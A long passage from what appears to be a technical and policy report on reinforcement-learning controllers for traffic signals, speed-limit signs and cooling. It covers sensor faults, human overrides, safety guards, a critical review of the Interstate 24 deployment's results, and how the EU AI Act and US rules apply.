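A network receives only numbers, which may not match actual conditions. If a camera reports an empty road, the camera may be dirty, a cable may have failed, or somebody may have interfered with the data. Readings that arrive late look genuine because they were accurate when recorded.

In one test, Mittag and colleagues shuffled some readings in time, so that each value stayed plausible but no longer fitted the others. They compare this to a software defect that mixes up signals. Deliberate tampering could have the same effect. A detector that summarised recent readings together found the change almost perfectly.

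However, unlike an accidental fault, a person who knows the detector's threshold can try to stay below it. High scores on random faults are therefore weak evidence of protection against tampering. Comparing readings with an independent source, such as a different type of sensor or the counts at the next junction, helps detect both faults and tampering.

The first response can be to stop using the reading and switch to a controller that doesn't need it, whether the cause is a fault or an attack. Staff should save the logs before they restart or replace anything, because a restart may erase the evidence needed to tell which it was.

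### Gurugram's manual evenings

Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that the Gurugram Metropolitan Development Authority, near Delhi, was upgrading 111 junctions with adaptive signals. Cameras estimate traffic and software adjusts the green times. Police often switched the signals to manual control during the morning and evening rush. One officer said the system worked in steady afternoon traffic, but that rush-hour queues would stretch for kilometres without manual control. The newspaper does not mention training in simulation, so the case is evidence about human override, not about learned controllers.

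In 2022, police expected the lights to need no manual intervention, according to Hindustan Times' *75 new adaptive traffic lights to be installed at 75 intersections*. Four years later, an assistant police commissioner said that officers regularly switched off the automatic timers and followed "no specific protocols". Congestion, flooded roads and diversions were among his reasons. A person on the spot may well handle flooding and diversions better than a camera.

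The cameras may explain some of the trouble with congestion. A GMDA official said they detect vehicles within 20 to 30 metres, enough for only about four queued cars per lane, and that heavy dust can blur them.

The authority reported that all 141 cameras worked and that its teams repaired faults within four hours. It kept no separate record of maintenance calls or minor breakdowns, so nobody can check that repair time. At one junction, reporters found that the signal was often not working and no officer was present.

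Unrecorded overrides distort a system's results. If police run a junction during its worst two hours, the average delay under automatic control covers only the easier hours and makes the system look better than it is. Engineers who later train a controller on that data may credit the software with green lights that an officer chose.

A good log of overrides would help identify design faults. If officers take over at one junction on 18 of 20 weekday evenings and at another on two, the first probably has a design fault. An officer standing in traffic can't fill in a form, so the cabinet should record the start, the end and the user automatically, and let the officer record the reason by pressing one button. The written protocol can then be short. It should name who may take over and for what reasons, keep minimum greens and crossing times in force, and return the junction to automatic control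 after a set time unless the officer renews the override. Hindustan Times' *GMDA plans more traffic signals that adjust to traffic flow* describes a tender for further signals with manual, automatic and vehicle-responsive modes, so override will remain part of the system.

### When people intervene too little or too late

Gurugram's officers intervened constantly, but human-factors researchers more often warn about the opposite problem, overreliance, in which people stop checking a machine because it is usually right. Regular drills help, and so do alarms that show the evidence behind them, such as a camera picture beside the count that the network received.

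Handover can also come too late. The controller hands over control, or the operator loses confidence in it, when the situation is already difficult and the operator hasn't been following events. For example, the road described earlier has room for 20 cars per lane between two signals. If one car per lane enters every two seconds and none can leave, the road fills in 40 seconds. An operator who needs a minute to open the camera feed and understand the problem is too late, however skilled, so a guard has to deal with it.

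Operators also need practice at manual control, because a good controller gives them few chances to run the junction themselves. A town can schedule manual sessions at quiet times, just as it would schedule tests of the fallback controller.

### Updating the controller

Retraining produces a new controller, even if engineers keep the same network layout and training program, so they have to repeat the staged tests. Saved logs reduce this work. Engineers can run the old and new controllers on 10,000 recorded situations, including every past incident, and compare their commands. If the commands match in 97% of the situations, people need to examine only the 300 where they differ.

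The next step is a release to a few sites. Three junctions running for four weeks give 84 junction-days. If nothing fails, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3.6% per junction-day, which would still allow three or four failures a day across 100 junctions. Another four weeks at 15 junctions without a failure would bring the total to 504 junction-days and lower the limit to 0.6%. These limits assume independent failures, so the sites should differ in layout and traffic.

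Staff must keep the last good version ready to run. A version includes the network's weights, the scaling of its inputs, the list of detectors, the mask and the guard settings. Staff should save and restore all of these together, because combining old weights with a new detector list could feed data on the north queue into the input meant for the west queue.

A stored version of the network no longer fits the junction if technicians have moved a detector or lengthened a crossing time since it was last used. Restoring it may also bring back a security flaw that a later update removed. Staff should retest the stored version whenever the site changes. If they haven't, the fallback controller is the safer choice.

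The town should decide in advance who may restore the controller's previous version and when. Restoring it should require less approval than installing a new one. For example, the operator on duty could restore it alone if any pedestrian wait exceeds the limit, while the next release would need the chief signal engineer's approval. If the vendor has to agree first, a fault that appears on Friday evening may last until Monday.

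### Frozen or still learning

One reason to let a controller keep learning is that traffic changes. Taschin and colleagues explain that as arrivals and driving habits shift, the values a network has learned for each phase become obsolete. A frozen controller then depends on somebody noticing the drift and paying for retraining. A controller that keeps learning can also detect undocumented facts about a site, such as the fact that a chiller thermometer read 2 °F too high in the DeepMind and Trane trials.

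A controller that keeps learning in service may still adapt poorly. Taschin and colleagues found that MetaLight, a meta-learning method for signal controllers, did reasonably well under some conditions but had errors of up to 22% under others.

Freezing the controller keeps the running version identical to the one that was tested. An engineer can rerun a decision from last month without first working out which of 30 nightly versions made it. The controller also builds up a longer record of running without incidents, which nightly updates would restart each day.

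A learning system can also adapt to a fault. Suppose a camera detects 1% fewer cars each week than the week before. If the controller and the prediction model both retrain every night, they adjust to the lower counts, and the prediction error hardly changes. After a year the camera misses 41% of the cars. A prediction model that was not retrained would show a growing error within weeks.

Daily retraining is defensible in a cooling plant, but at a junction it is better to keep the controller fixed by default. The town can still collect data every day, retrain the controller offline once or twice a year, and release the result as a new version. It should keep comparing camera counts with the hand count from the last acceptance test, so that a gradual decline in what the cameras detect doesn't become the baseline.

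## What field deployments have shown

The deployment of a simulation-trained controller on Interstate 24, between Nashville and Murfreesboro in Tennessee, has an unusually full public record. Electronic signs above the highway change the legal speed limit as traffic slows, to warn drivers before they reach the back of a queue. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how a team led from Vanderbilt University trained and tested the controller, then used it to control 67 signs starting on 8 March 2024.

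### Eight simulated signs, 67 real ones

The team used multi-agent reinforcement learning to train eight controllers together on seven simulated miles of four-lane highway. Each simulation lasted two hours. In the first hour, heavy traffic met a busy entry ramp and a queue formed. In the second, the team halved the traffic on the main road so that the queue could clear. The team set only 5% of the simulated drivers to obey the signs, because it expected few real drivers to do so. An obedient driver can also slow the cars behind, so more than 5% may travel near the limit.

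All the controllers share one neural network, which makes it easy to add more signs. Each controller receives the speed and occupancy (the share of time that vehicles cover the detection point) at its own radar and at the next one upstream, along with the limit chosen by the next sign downstream. It then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. Its reward penalises high limits in congested traffic, and favours gradual reductions before a queue and high limits on a clear road.

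Before using the network on the real highway, the team ran it at 34 signs on a simulated 17-mile stretch. *MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that in simulated traffic the network improved safety by 63.4% over no control, and mobility by 58.6% over the handwritten rules then in use on the interstate. The real signs cover about 17 miles in each direction.

### The mask and its 10 mph step

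The US manual on traffic control devices lets the limit fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next when a group of signs warns of slowing traffic. An action mask enforces this by allowing only limits that satisfy

$$a_i \le a_{i-1} + 10$$

where $a_i$ is the limit at one sign and $a_{i-1}$ is the limit at the next sign downstream.

Suppose a sign at the back of a queue shows 30. Counting upstream from it, the next signs can show at most 40, 50, 60 and 70. With signs half a mile apart, the limit needs about two miles to fall from 70 to 30. Drivers see 60 a mile and a half before they see 30, which gives a driver who keeps to each limit just under two minutes between the two signs. The mask doesn't restrict increases after the queue, so the limit can jump from 30 to 70 at one sign.

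Within each 30-second update, the signs set their limits in order, starting with the one furthest downstream, so a new queue can change the whole sequence at once. If each sign had to use its neighbour's setting from the previous update, the 60 limit would appear 90 seconds after the 30 limit.

### Three safety guards

Three guards can then change the limit that the network has picked.

| Guard | What it prevents | Example |
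|---|---|---|
| Speed matching | Limits far from the actual speed of traffic | The network picks 30, but traffic moves at 46 mph and the next sign shows 50. The guard posts 50. |
| Maximum limit | Limits above what a stretch of road allows | The network picks 70 on a stretch with a maximum of 55. The guard posts 55. |
| Debounce | A single sign with a higher limit than both neighbours | Drivers would meet 30, 60 and 50. The guard changes the 60 to 50. |

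Speed matching acts only when the network picks a limit of 30, or picks 70 on a road with high occupancy. It then sets the limit to the traffic speed rounded up to the next multiple of 10, within the step rule. The traffic management centre asked for this guard so that the limits would be easy to explain to drivers. The guard also rules out more unusual strategies, such as slowing cars well ahead of a stop-and-go wave to dissolve it.

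The team's two papers on the real system use different debounce formulas. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the middle limit with the lower of its neighbours, which would turn 30, 60, 50 into 30, 30, 50. The 2025 paper uses the higher neighbour. Either formula removes the bounce, but anyone copying the guard should check it against the team's released code.

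The order of the guards matters too. The maximum-limit guard runs after a speed has been selected for every sign, and the published procedure doesn't apply the mask again. Suppose a sign with a maximum of 55 mph was set to 60, and the next sign upstream was therefore set to 70. When the guard lowers the 60 to 55, drivers would face a 15 mph drop between the signs. The state's traffic software checks all limits before posting them and should catch this, but any acceptance test should include this case.

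### The shadow test and the measured mismatch

From 1 January to 8 March 2024, the controller ran in shadow mode on live radar data. The team adjusted the mask and guards until they were satisfied with the controller's behaviour. Later versions also ran on live data at Vanderbilt for about a month, then went through an acceptance test with the state's software. By December 2024 the team had released 16 software versions, some of which refined the speed-limit algorithm. Results covering many months may therefore combine several versions.

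The simulated sensors used in training updated every minute, while the real radars reported every 30 seconds and the controller received averages over 90 seconds. To measure the overall mismatch between simulated and real data, the team sampled 1,000 sets of readings from each of ten simulation runs and each of ten real rush hours. They compared the samples using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which the values in one sample would have to move to match the other. If every simulated speed were 5 mph too high and nothing else differed, the distance would be 5 mph.

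The simulation runs closely resembled one another. The real rush hours varied more from day to day, and the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real readings was larger than the distances within either group. In their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the controller is robust to this mismatch because the guards rarely changed its decisions. Rare corrections are weak evidence of robustness, since a sign that always showed 70 would also need little correction on an empty road at night. The Wasserstein distance is limited too, because it compares only the readings and can't show whether real drivers respond to a lower limit as the simulated ones did.

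### What "98% in control" means

The system made about 35 million decisions in its first six months, which is mainly evidence that it kept running. Its 67 signs each decide every 30 seconds, which adds up to 192,960 decisions a day, and most of those concern ordinary traffic.

The system would have made about 35.5 million decisions if it had run without interruption from 8 March to 8 September, but the analysed data contain 34.0 million. The missing 1.5 million equal more than seven days of operation by the whole system. Outages, software updates or lost logs could each explain the gap, and each would have different implications for safety.

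The table shows how often the learned controller's choice stood without a change by the guards.

| Direction and time | All signs | Only signs with a maximum of 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, whole day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, whole day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 84.4% | 86.5% |

The 98% figure excludes signs with lower maximum limits. That is reasonable for judging the network, because the maximum-limit guard corrects those signs whenever traffic is light, but it is less reasonable for describing the system drivers encounter.

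The guards also changed the network's decisions most often in heavy traffic, when speed limits matter most. In the eastbound peak, they changed 13.5% of decisions even at the 70 mph signs. If that peak lasts four hours, it accounts for over 90% of the day's eastbound guard interventions.

Masked choices count as the network's own in all these figures, so a high percentage doesn't show how often the network would have broken the 10 mph rule without the mask. To measure that, engineers would have to log the network's preferred limit before masking.

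### Earlier and more accurate warnings

The strongest results concern warnings. A 4.2-mile section of the interstate has 276 high-resolution cameras, which track individual vehicles far more precisely than the radars do. The team used camera data from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 to calculate the paths of virtual cars past seven signs. If a car's speed fell below 30 mph between two signs, the first sign should have shown 30 mph as the car passed it.

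| Controller and its input | Data used to judge it | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules, radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned, radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned, radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned, camera speeds averaged across lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The reported 14% improvement is a gain of 14 percentage points, from 74.4% to 88.6%. The share of warnings missed fell from 25.6% to 11.4%, so the learned controller missed fewer than half as many, without raising more false alarms.

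During this test, the learned controller set the speed limits while the handwritten rules ran in the background. The rules therefore faced traffic that the learned controller may have influenced, though this would have made little difference if few drivers obeyed the signs. A correct warning also means only that the sign showed the right number, not that the driver slowed down.

The third row of the table shows a risk for other cities in evaluating a controller with the same sensors it relies on, because the evaluation can't detect what those sensors miss. The controller missed only 2% of warnings when measured with the radars that supply its readings, but more than five times as many when measured with the cameras.

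To measure response times, the team marked 546 unexpected slowdowns in the radar data, such as queues behind crashes. The learned controller responded in less than a minute on average and the handwritten rules in 2.15 minutes, a reduction of 75%, or about a minute and a half. The team measured from when congestion appeared in the radar data, so these figures exclude the time a queue takes to reach a detector.

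The traffic management centre recorded 337 of these slowdowns, on average more than nine minutes after they began. Some staff now treat an unexpected low limit as an alarm and check the nearby cameras. This benefit comes from good radar data as well as from the learned controller.

### The 26% fall in crashes

Zhang and colleagues also report that the speed-limit system reduced the crash rate by 26%, comparing the year before the signs started working on 20 June 2023 with the year after. They call the data preliminary. A sign counts as active when it shows a speed limit below its maximum.

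| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest sign active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Nearest sign inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The total hardly changed. The 26% appears to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise, on the assumption that crashes near active signs would otherwise have risen too. Even on that assumption, adding the percentages is slightly wrong, because a 12% rise would have brought crashes near active signs to 20.7 a month, and 15.8 is 24% below that.

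The learned controller was also in use for less than four months of the "after" year. Handwritten rules set the speed limits for the rest, and the team combined both periods to get a larger sample. The 26% therefore reflects variable speed limits under both controllers and can't show that learning made them safer.

The active and inactive categories are also partly reconstructed. The signs weren't working in the first year, so the team ran that year's radar data through the algorithm to work out when they would have been active. Small errors in this reconstruction would move crashes from one row of the table to the other, and a shift of two or three crashes a month would produce nearly the whole pattern even if the signs prevented none. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, found the older radar data too limited to fully represent traffic before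 the signs, and used data from another supplier instead.

Chance could also explain part of the fall in crashes near active signs. The monthly rates correspond to about 221 crashes in the first year and 190 in the second. If crashes occur independently, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The fall in secondary crashes, from about 86 to 43, is much too large for chance to explain.

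The best argument that the system had a real benefit is a comparison with other highways near Nashville. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) reports that crashes over the same period rose by about 19% on Interstate 65 and 9% on Interstate 40. If crashes on Interstate 24 had risen at similar rates, it would have had 46 to 50 a month in the second year. It had 42.3, which is 8 to 15% lower. This comparison doesn't rely on the active and inactive categories, but the highways differ in other ways and the counts may not cover the same kinds of crash.

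### Crashes while the learned controller was in charge

The state's report comes closer to isolating the effect of the learned controller, because it divides the results into three phases and compares each with the same months in earlier years.

| Phase | How limits were chosen | Recorded crashes | Rear-end crashes | Serious-injury crashes | Cost of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 2023 | Handwritten rules | 448 to 369 (−18%) | −17% | 6 to 4 | −30% |
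| September 2023–February 2024 | Handwritten rules in new software | 827 to 822 (−1%) | 0% | 14 to 17 | −18% |
| March–December 2024 | Learned controller | 1,528 to 1,283 (−16%) | −23% | 27 to 30 | +14% |

The 23% fall in rear-end crashes is encouraging, since queue warnings should prevent such crashes. But total crashes had already fallen by 18% in the first phase, under handwritten rules, so the table gives little reason to credit the learned controller with the later fall. New lane-control signs above the highway, which began working in June 2023, could also have contributed in all three phases.

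The report attributes the 14% rise in crash costs mainly to serious injuries, but this doesn't fit its own numbers. Three more serious-injury crashes, at about $1.25 million each, would add less than $4 million, and one fewer fatal crash would subtract $13.2 million, yet the reported costs rose by $32.5 million. The total may be based on the number of injured people instead of crashes, or it may include many more minor injuries.

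All these figures depend on what gets recorded. Over about five months, the law-enforcement database contained 45% of the crashes that the highway cameras detected, and the traffic centre's database contained 56%. Neither database contained the remaining 36%. If the law-enforcement share had slipped from 45% to 38%, recorded crashes would have fallen by 16% even if the actual number of crashes had stayed the same. There is no evidence that this happened, and the traffic centre logged a larger share of crashes after the new system arrived. Still, the camera count would be a better basis for future comparisons, at least on the section that has cameras.

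### What outside evaluators found

The people who measured these results were rarely independent. The Vanderbilt team developed the controller and wrote the papers about it. The engineering company Stantec evaluated the project for the state and also managed it. Daniel Work, a senior member of the Vanderbilt team, checked the quality of one draft of the state's report. These ties make outside evaluations more valuable, but they don't mean the figures are wrong.

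Gu and Han, at the University of Tennessee, didn't build the system, although the state funded their study. They found that the speed-limit and lane-control signs together had smaller benefits than the developers reported. Secondary crashes fell by 13.8% rather than 50%, and rear-end crashes fell by 14.0%. Crashes with suspected serious injuries fell by 18.1%, while the state's own count of serious-injury crashes rose. Different dates and databases may explain much of this disagreement. Gu and Han note that several crash databases exist and that nobody fully knows how they differ.

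Gu and Han also estimate a return of $1.13 for every dollar spent on the whole corridor project, far below the state's $4.98. The state assumed a 15-year life and a discount rate of 3.1%, while they used 10 years and 7%. The larger difference is in the value of prevented crashes, which the state puts at $29.8 million a year and Gu and Han at $10.1 million. Using the lower figure with the state's other assumptions and costs gives a return of about $1.75. Both estimates cover gantries, radars and other equipment, so neither gives the value of replacing handwritten rules with a learned controller.

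Traffic flow didn't show the 58.6% improvement in mobility that the simulation had suggested. In the state's data for March to December 2024, the average westbound trip took 23.5 minutes, compared with 21.9 in the same months of 2021 and 2022. Gu and Han found that peak congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier after the signs arrived and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. They think cautious settings in the speed-limit system are the likely reason. Traffic also grew by 8% in the state's count, so the longer trips don't prove that the controller slowed people down.

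Two federal summaries have since repeated these results, but each applies one figure too broadly. The title of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the system with 14% fewer crashes on the corridor, but that figure covers only crashes near active signs. The same page gives a 7% fall in primary crashes overall. The department's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor Reduced Overall* (2026) reports an 18.1% fall in crashes overall, which is Gu and Han's figure for suspected serious injuries only. It also reports that the average westbound trip lengthened from 26 to 32.5 minutes in the two years after the signs were introduced and then stabilised.

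The state could run a fairer test by alternating the learned controller and the handwritten rules from week to week. It refused to switch the signs off for a comparison because it didn't want to deprive drivers of a possible benefit, but under this design drivers would always have warnings. The rules were already running in the background in June 2024. The corridor records roughly 1,500 crashes a year, so about a year of alternating weeks would have a good chance of detecting a 14% difference in crashes. It would take longer if bad weather made crashes cluster. The same test would show whether one controller produces longer trips.

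The learned controller seems to have run almost continuously. In *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, Vanderbilt University reports 70 million decisions in the first year, close to the maximum possible for 67 signs. In July 2025, the Tennessee Department of Transportation listed the wider decision system as in full-time use and described it as "now learning from real-world scenarios". The Vanderbilt papers, however, describe a network trained in simulation and revised through software releases, so the department's description probably refers to the wider system or to the developers' revisions.

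### Signal trials in Lemgo, Manchester and Cambridge

Public evidence about learned traffic signals is more limited. The Lemgo controller ran real lights in 2022, but the shorter waits reported for an earlier version came from simulation, as did the 10 to 15% improvement in traffic flow that Fraunhofer IOSB-INA publicised that year.

Fraunhofer also presented Lemgo as the first real-world test of this kind of signal control. But in July 2023, Müller and Sabatelli wrote that no such system had been deployed in practice. Müller had led the Lemgo design, so he almost certainly knew about the trial. Most likely, they counted only systems in regular service as "deployed in practice", which would exclude a supervised trial at one junction. Lemgo shows that a learned controller can operate real signals, which is a much smaller achievement than running a city's signals for years.

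The claim to be first is still doubtful, because VivaCity, a British company that makes traffic sensors, announced in 2020 that its learned controller was running signals in Greater Manchester. It has since worked on a trial in Cambridge. A company's announcement is reasonable evidence that a trial took place, but it only weakly supports any figure for the time saved.

A council that is offered such a system should ask for measured waiting times under both the new controller and well-tuned existing signals. The measurements should come from sensors that the controller doesn't use, because shared sensors can make a controller look better than it is, as happened on Interstate 24. They should also cover pedestrians, neighbouring junctions and every hour when staff or a fallback controller took over.

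### Cooling at Meta's data centres

Meta used a physics-based simulation of a data centre to train a cooling controller that sets how much air the supply fans deliver. In 2024 Meta reported that the controller had reduced fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average at a pilot site.

Meta's deployment is a closer parallel to Lemgo than the DeepMind and Trane trials are, because in those trials the controller learned from the buildings. But the site is private, and Meta both ran the controller and measured the savings. The 20% saving applies only to the supply fans, so if those fans used 5% of a site's electricity, the total saving would be 1%. A city with its own cooling plant would need to know the total saving, the highest temperatures reached, and how often the old controls had to take over.

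## Legal duties and public accountability

In the European Union, a learned controller's legal duties depend mainly on whether it counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence. Annex III, point 2 of the Act covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, explains that a failure could endanger many people and disrupt ordinary life.

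### Is a green-time controller a safety component?

The current definition of a safety component comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in its guide *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the second criterion can include systems that seem unrelated to safety.

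A vendor has a respectable argument that a network that only sets green times, at a junction with an independent conflict monitor, falls outside the high-risk category. The network's purpose is to shorten queues, and under the Omnibus's preamble, systems meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not have a safety function. Recital 55 also describes safety components as protective systems, such as a fire alarm, that are "not necessary in order for the system to function", whereas choosing the next green is a traffic signal's ordinary work. Finally, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission says to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, and a conflict monitor stops the most dangerous failure, conflicting greens.

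The opposite argument relies on the second half of the definition. A malfunctioning network could keep a pedestrian waiting for ten minutes or let a queue block an ambulance while showing only legal greens, which no conflict monitor will stop. The draft guidelines also list as high-risk a system that monitors traffic and "adjust[s] traffic lights accordingly". Their example of a system that is not high-risk is an analytics platform that gives advice but does not directly trigger changes in traffic management.

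The guidelines' reasoning is weaker than their examples. They say that adjusting the lights protects the physical integrity of the traffic management system, but a badly timed green light doesn't damage equipment. They also exclude the analytics platform partly because traffic can function without it, whereas Recital 55 treats the same independence as typical of a safety component. The European Commission published this draft in May 2026, before the new definition became law. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

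On balance, a city should plan for a high-risk classification. The definition covers malfunctions as well as purposes, and the only official example that closely matches a learned signal controller is on the high-risk list. The vendor has a stronger case against this classification if independent fixed rules also limit waiting times and keep queues out of the next junction, because few malfunctions could then hurt anyone. Advertising fewer crashes weakens that case, since sales material counts as evidence of a system's intended purpose.

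Having a person approve the commands does not change the classification. A vendor also cannot avoid the category by selling one module that recommends a phase and another that requests it, because the European Commission assesses linked AI systems as a whole.

### Who has to be running it

The draft guidelines add that a system is high-risk under point 2 only if a national government has designated the body using it as a "critical entity" under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. For roads, a critical entity can be a road authority or an operator of intelligent transport systems, but not a public body for which traffic management is a minor activity. This condition may matter more than the definition. A town like Lemgo, with one junction run by a learned controller, might have none of the duties that a large city using the same software has.

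The requirement that an operator be designated is open to challenge. The AI Act borrows the Directive's definition of critical *infrastructure*, which covers equipment necessary for an essential service, whether or not anyone has designated its operator. Pedestrians also need the same protection in a town with a designated operator as in a town without one. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), an Irish law firm's briefing, nevertheless treats designation as one of three conditions that must all hold.

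A designated body doesn't have to tell vendors that it is designated. It can instead use its tender to require that they meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Residents may therefore be unable to find out whether the law protects them or only a contract does.

The table applies the draft guidelines to other city equipment, assuming that a critical entity runs it. The last column is a judgement, since few of the examples match exactly.

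| Equipment | Nearest official example | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that lower speed limits before a queue | None | High-risk, because warning drivers is a safety purpose |
| Drinking-water pumps | A sensor that monitors water pressure is high-risk | High-risk if the controller guards the pressure, doubtful if it only saves electricity |
| Storm-tank gate | Predicting sewage overflow that affects drinking water is high-risk | Probably high-risk if the gate prevents such an overflow |
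| District heating or cooling | A patrol robot that cannot intervene is not high-risk | Depends on whether a malfunction could endanger people |
| Data-centre cooling | Fire-alarm control is high-risk, improving operations is not | Usually not high-risk |
| Street lighting | None, and Annex III doesn't name it | Probably not high-risk |

Street lighting is an odd omission, because a dark crossing can be as dangerous as a badly timed signal. A learned controller built into a pump or chiller may also fall under the EU's separate Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add AI safety requirements to that regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

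### When the duties start

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. They apply to AI in regulated products such as lifts from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, even if technical standards are late.

The Act's rules do not apply to a system already in use on 2 December 2027 unless its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private water company could therefore keep an older pump controller exempt indefinitely, but a city would have to bring its traffic signal controllers into compliance by the 2030 deadline.

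The exception also covers further units of the same "type and model" if the design stays unchanged. This condition is easier to apply to a pump than to a neural network. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA expects every junction to need its own trained controller, and the European Union has not explained whether a controller with new weights for a different junction counts as another unit or a new design.

### What the vendor and the city must do

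The Act calls the vendor the "provider" and the body that uses the system, normally the city, the "deployer".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Operators must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. A controller that acts once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day, so nobody can approve each one. Oversight therefore requires useful alarms, a working override and a fallback that takes over when somebody presses stop.

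Under **Article 15**, vendors must make the system accurate, secure and able to withstand faults, for example by including a backup. If it keeps learning in service, they must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the data used later. For example, if short green lights drive away 10% of a side street's traffic each year, and retraining shortens them further to match the lower count, only 59% of the traffic remains after five years and the street appears from the data to need little green time. Engineers who retrain a controller offline once a year can create the same loop, although the rule is worded for systems that learn in service.

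Article 26 requires the city to follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and make sure that any input data it controls are suitable. The city must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk, and it must keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is short for a junction, because an engineer investigating a fault in January would have no logs from the previous January for comparison. Decision logs are small enough that a city can easily keep two or three years of them.

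Article 43 requires vendors of infrastructure systems to check their own systems before release, with no outside body involved. A substantial modification requires a new check, but changes planned and documented at the first check do not count as substantial. For example, a vendor might state in advance that it will retrain the network every quarter, leave the guards unchanged and reject any version that lengthens the longest pedestrian wait. This is sensible if the limits are tight. But a vendor could also describe the planned changes so broadly that almost any update would be exempt, so the city should read that part of the file before it signs.

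After release, **Article 72** requires the vendor to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The Omnibus replaced the planned compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish with guidance by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin. **Article 73** requires the vendor to report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

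Vendors had hoped to show compliance by following European standards. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one of these standards, on quality management, as published. The others were still in development.

### What residents do not get

Some public bodies must assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. *Article 27*, the European Commission's official online text of the rule, exempts the infrastructure systems covered by Annex III, point 2, and the Omnibus's preamble lists no change to this exemption.

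Infrastructure systems need only national registration, and the entry does not have to be published, whereas other high-risk AI systems go into a largely public EU database. People affected by certain decisions made with high-risk AI can ask for an explanation, but not when the decision was made with an infrastructure system.

Security is a fair reason for keeping some details private. Lawmakers may have assumed that pumps and signals do not make decisions about individuals, but this is less convincing at a crossing. A controller that repeatedly makes a side street wait, or gives an older person too little time to cross, treats groups of people differently even without identifying anyone. A city can still do the assessment voluntarily.

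The Act allows vendors to test high-risk systems in real conditions before release, normally for up to six months, but participants must give informed consent. Nobody can collect consent from every driver who approaches a junction, so either passing drivers are not legally participants, or a trial like the one in Lemgo would need a different legal basis.

### American rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The main binding rules for traffic signals are in the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), the source of the 10 mph rule on Interstate 24. Federal regulations make the MUTCD the national standard on roads open to the public, and states had until January 2026 to adopt its latest edition or a conforming state manual.

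In the MUTCD, "shall" marks a requirement, while "should" marks a recommendation that engineers may depart from for good reason. The manual's walking speed for pedestrian timing, 3.5 feet (1.07 metres) per second, is a recommendation. At that speed, pedestrians at Alsaqabi's junction would need about three more seconds to cross than at 1.2 metres per second. The manual mainly covers what signals show and the intervals that protect people between greens. Its rules don't depend on whether an engineer or a neural network chose the length of a green.

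The state, county or city with jurisdiction over a road remains responsible for its traffic signals. An injured person would usually sue under state law, and states differ in how far they protect public bodies from lawsuits. Many protect policy choices more than careless maintenance, so a decision to buy a learned controller may be harder to challenge than a failure to repair its cameras. Montana has gone further than most states with a 2025 law that requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. Whether the law covers traffic signals depends on how the state defines critical infrastructure.

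In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber agency and several partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the AI, decide whether the task needs it, assign responsibility for it, and build in human oversight and a safe way to fail. This advice is good but not binding on American cities.

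### Safety standards

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment whose correct operation protects people. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, considers how AI fits into it. For the green-time question, it helpfully distinguishes two kinds of AI system outside the safety function. One kind can still affect the safety function indirectly, for example by making the safety device act more often. The other has no effect because engineers have separated it well enough from the safety function.

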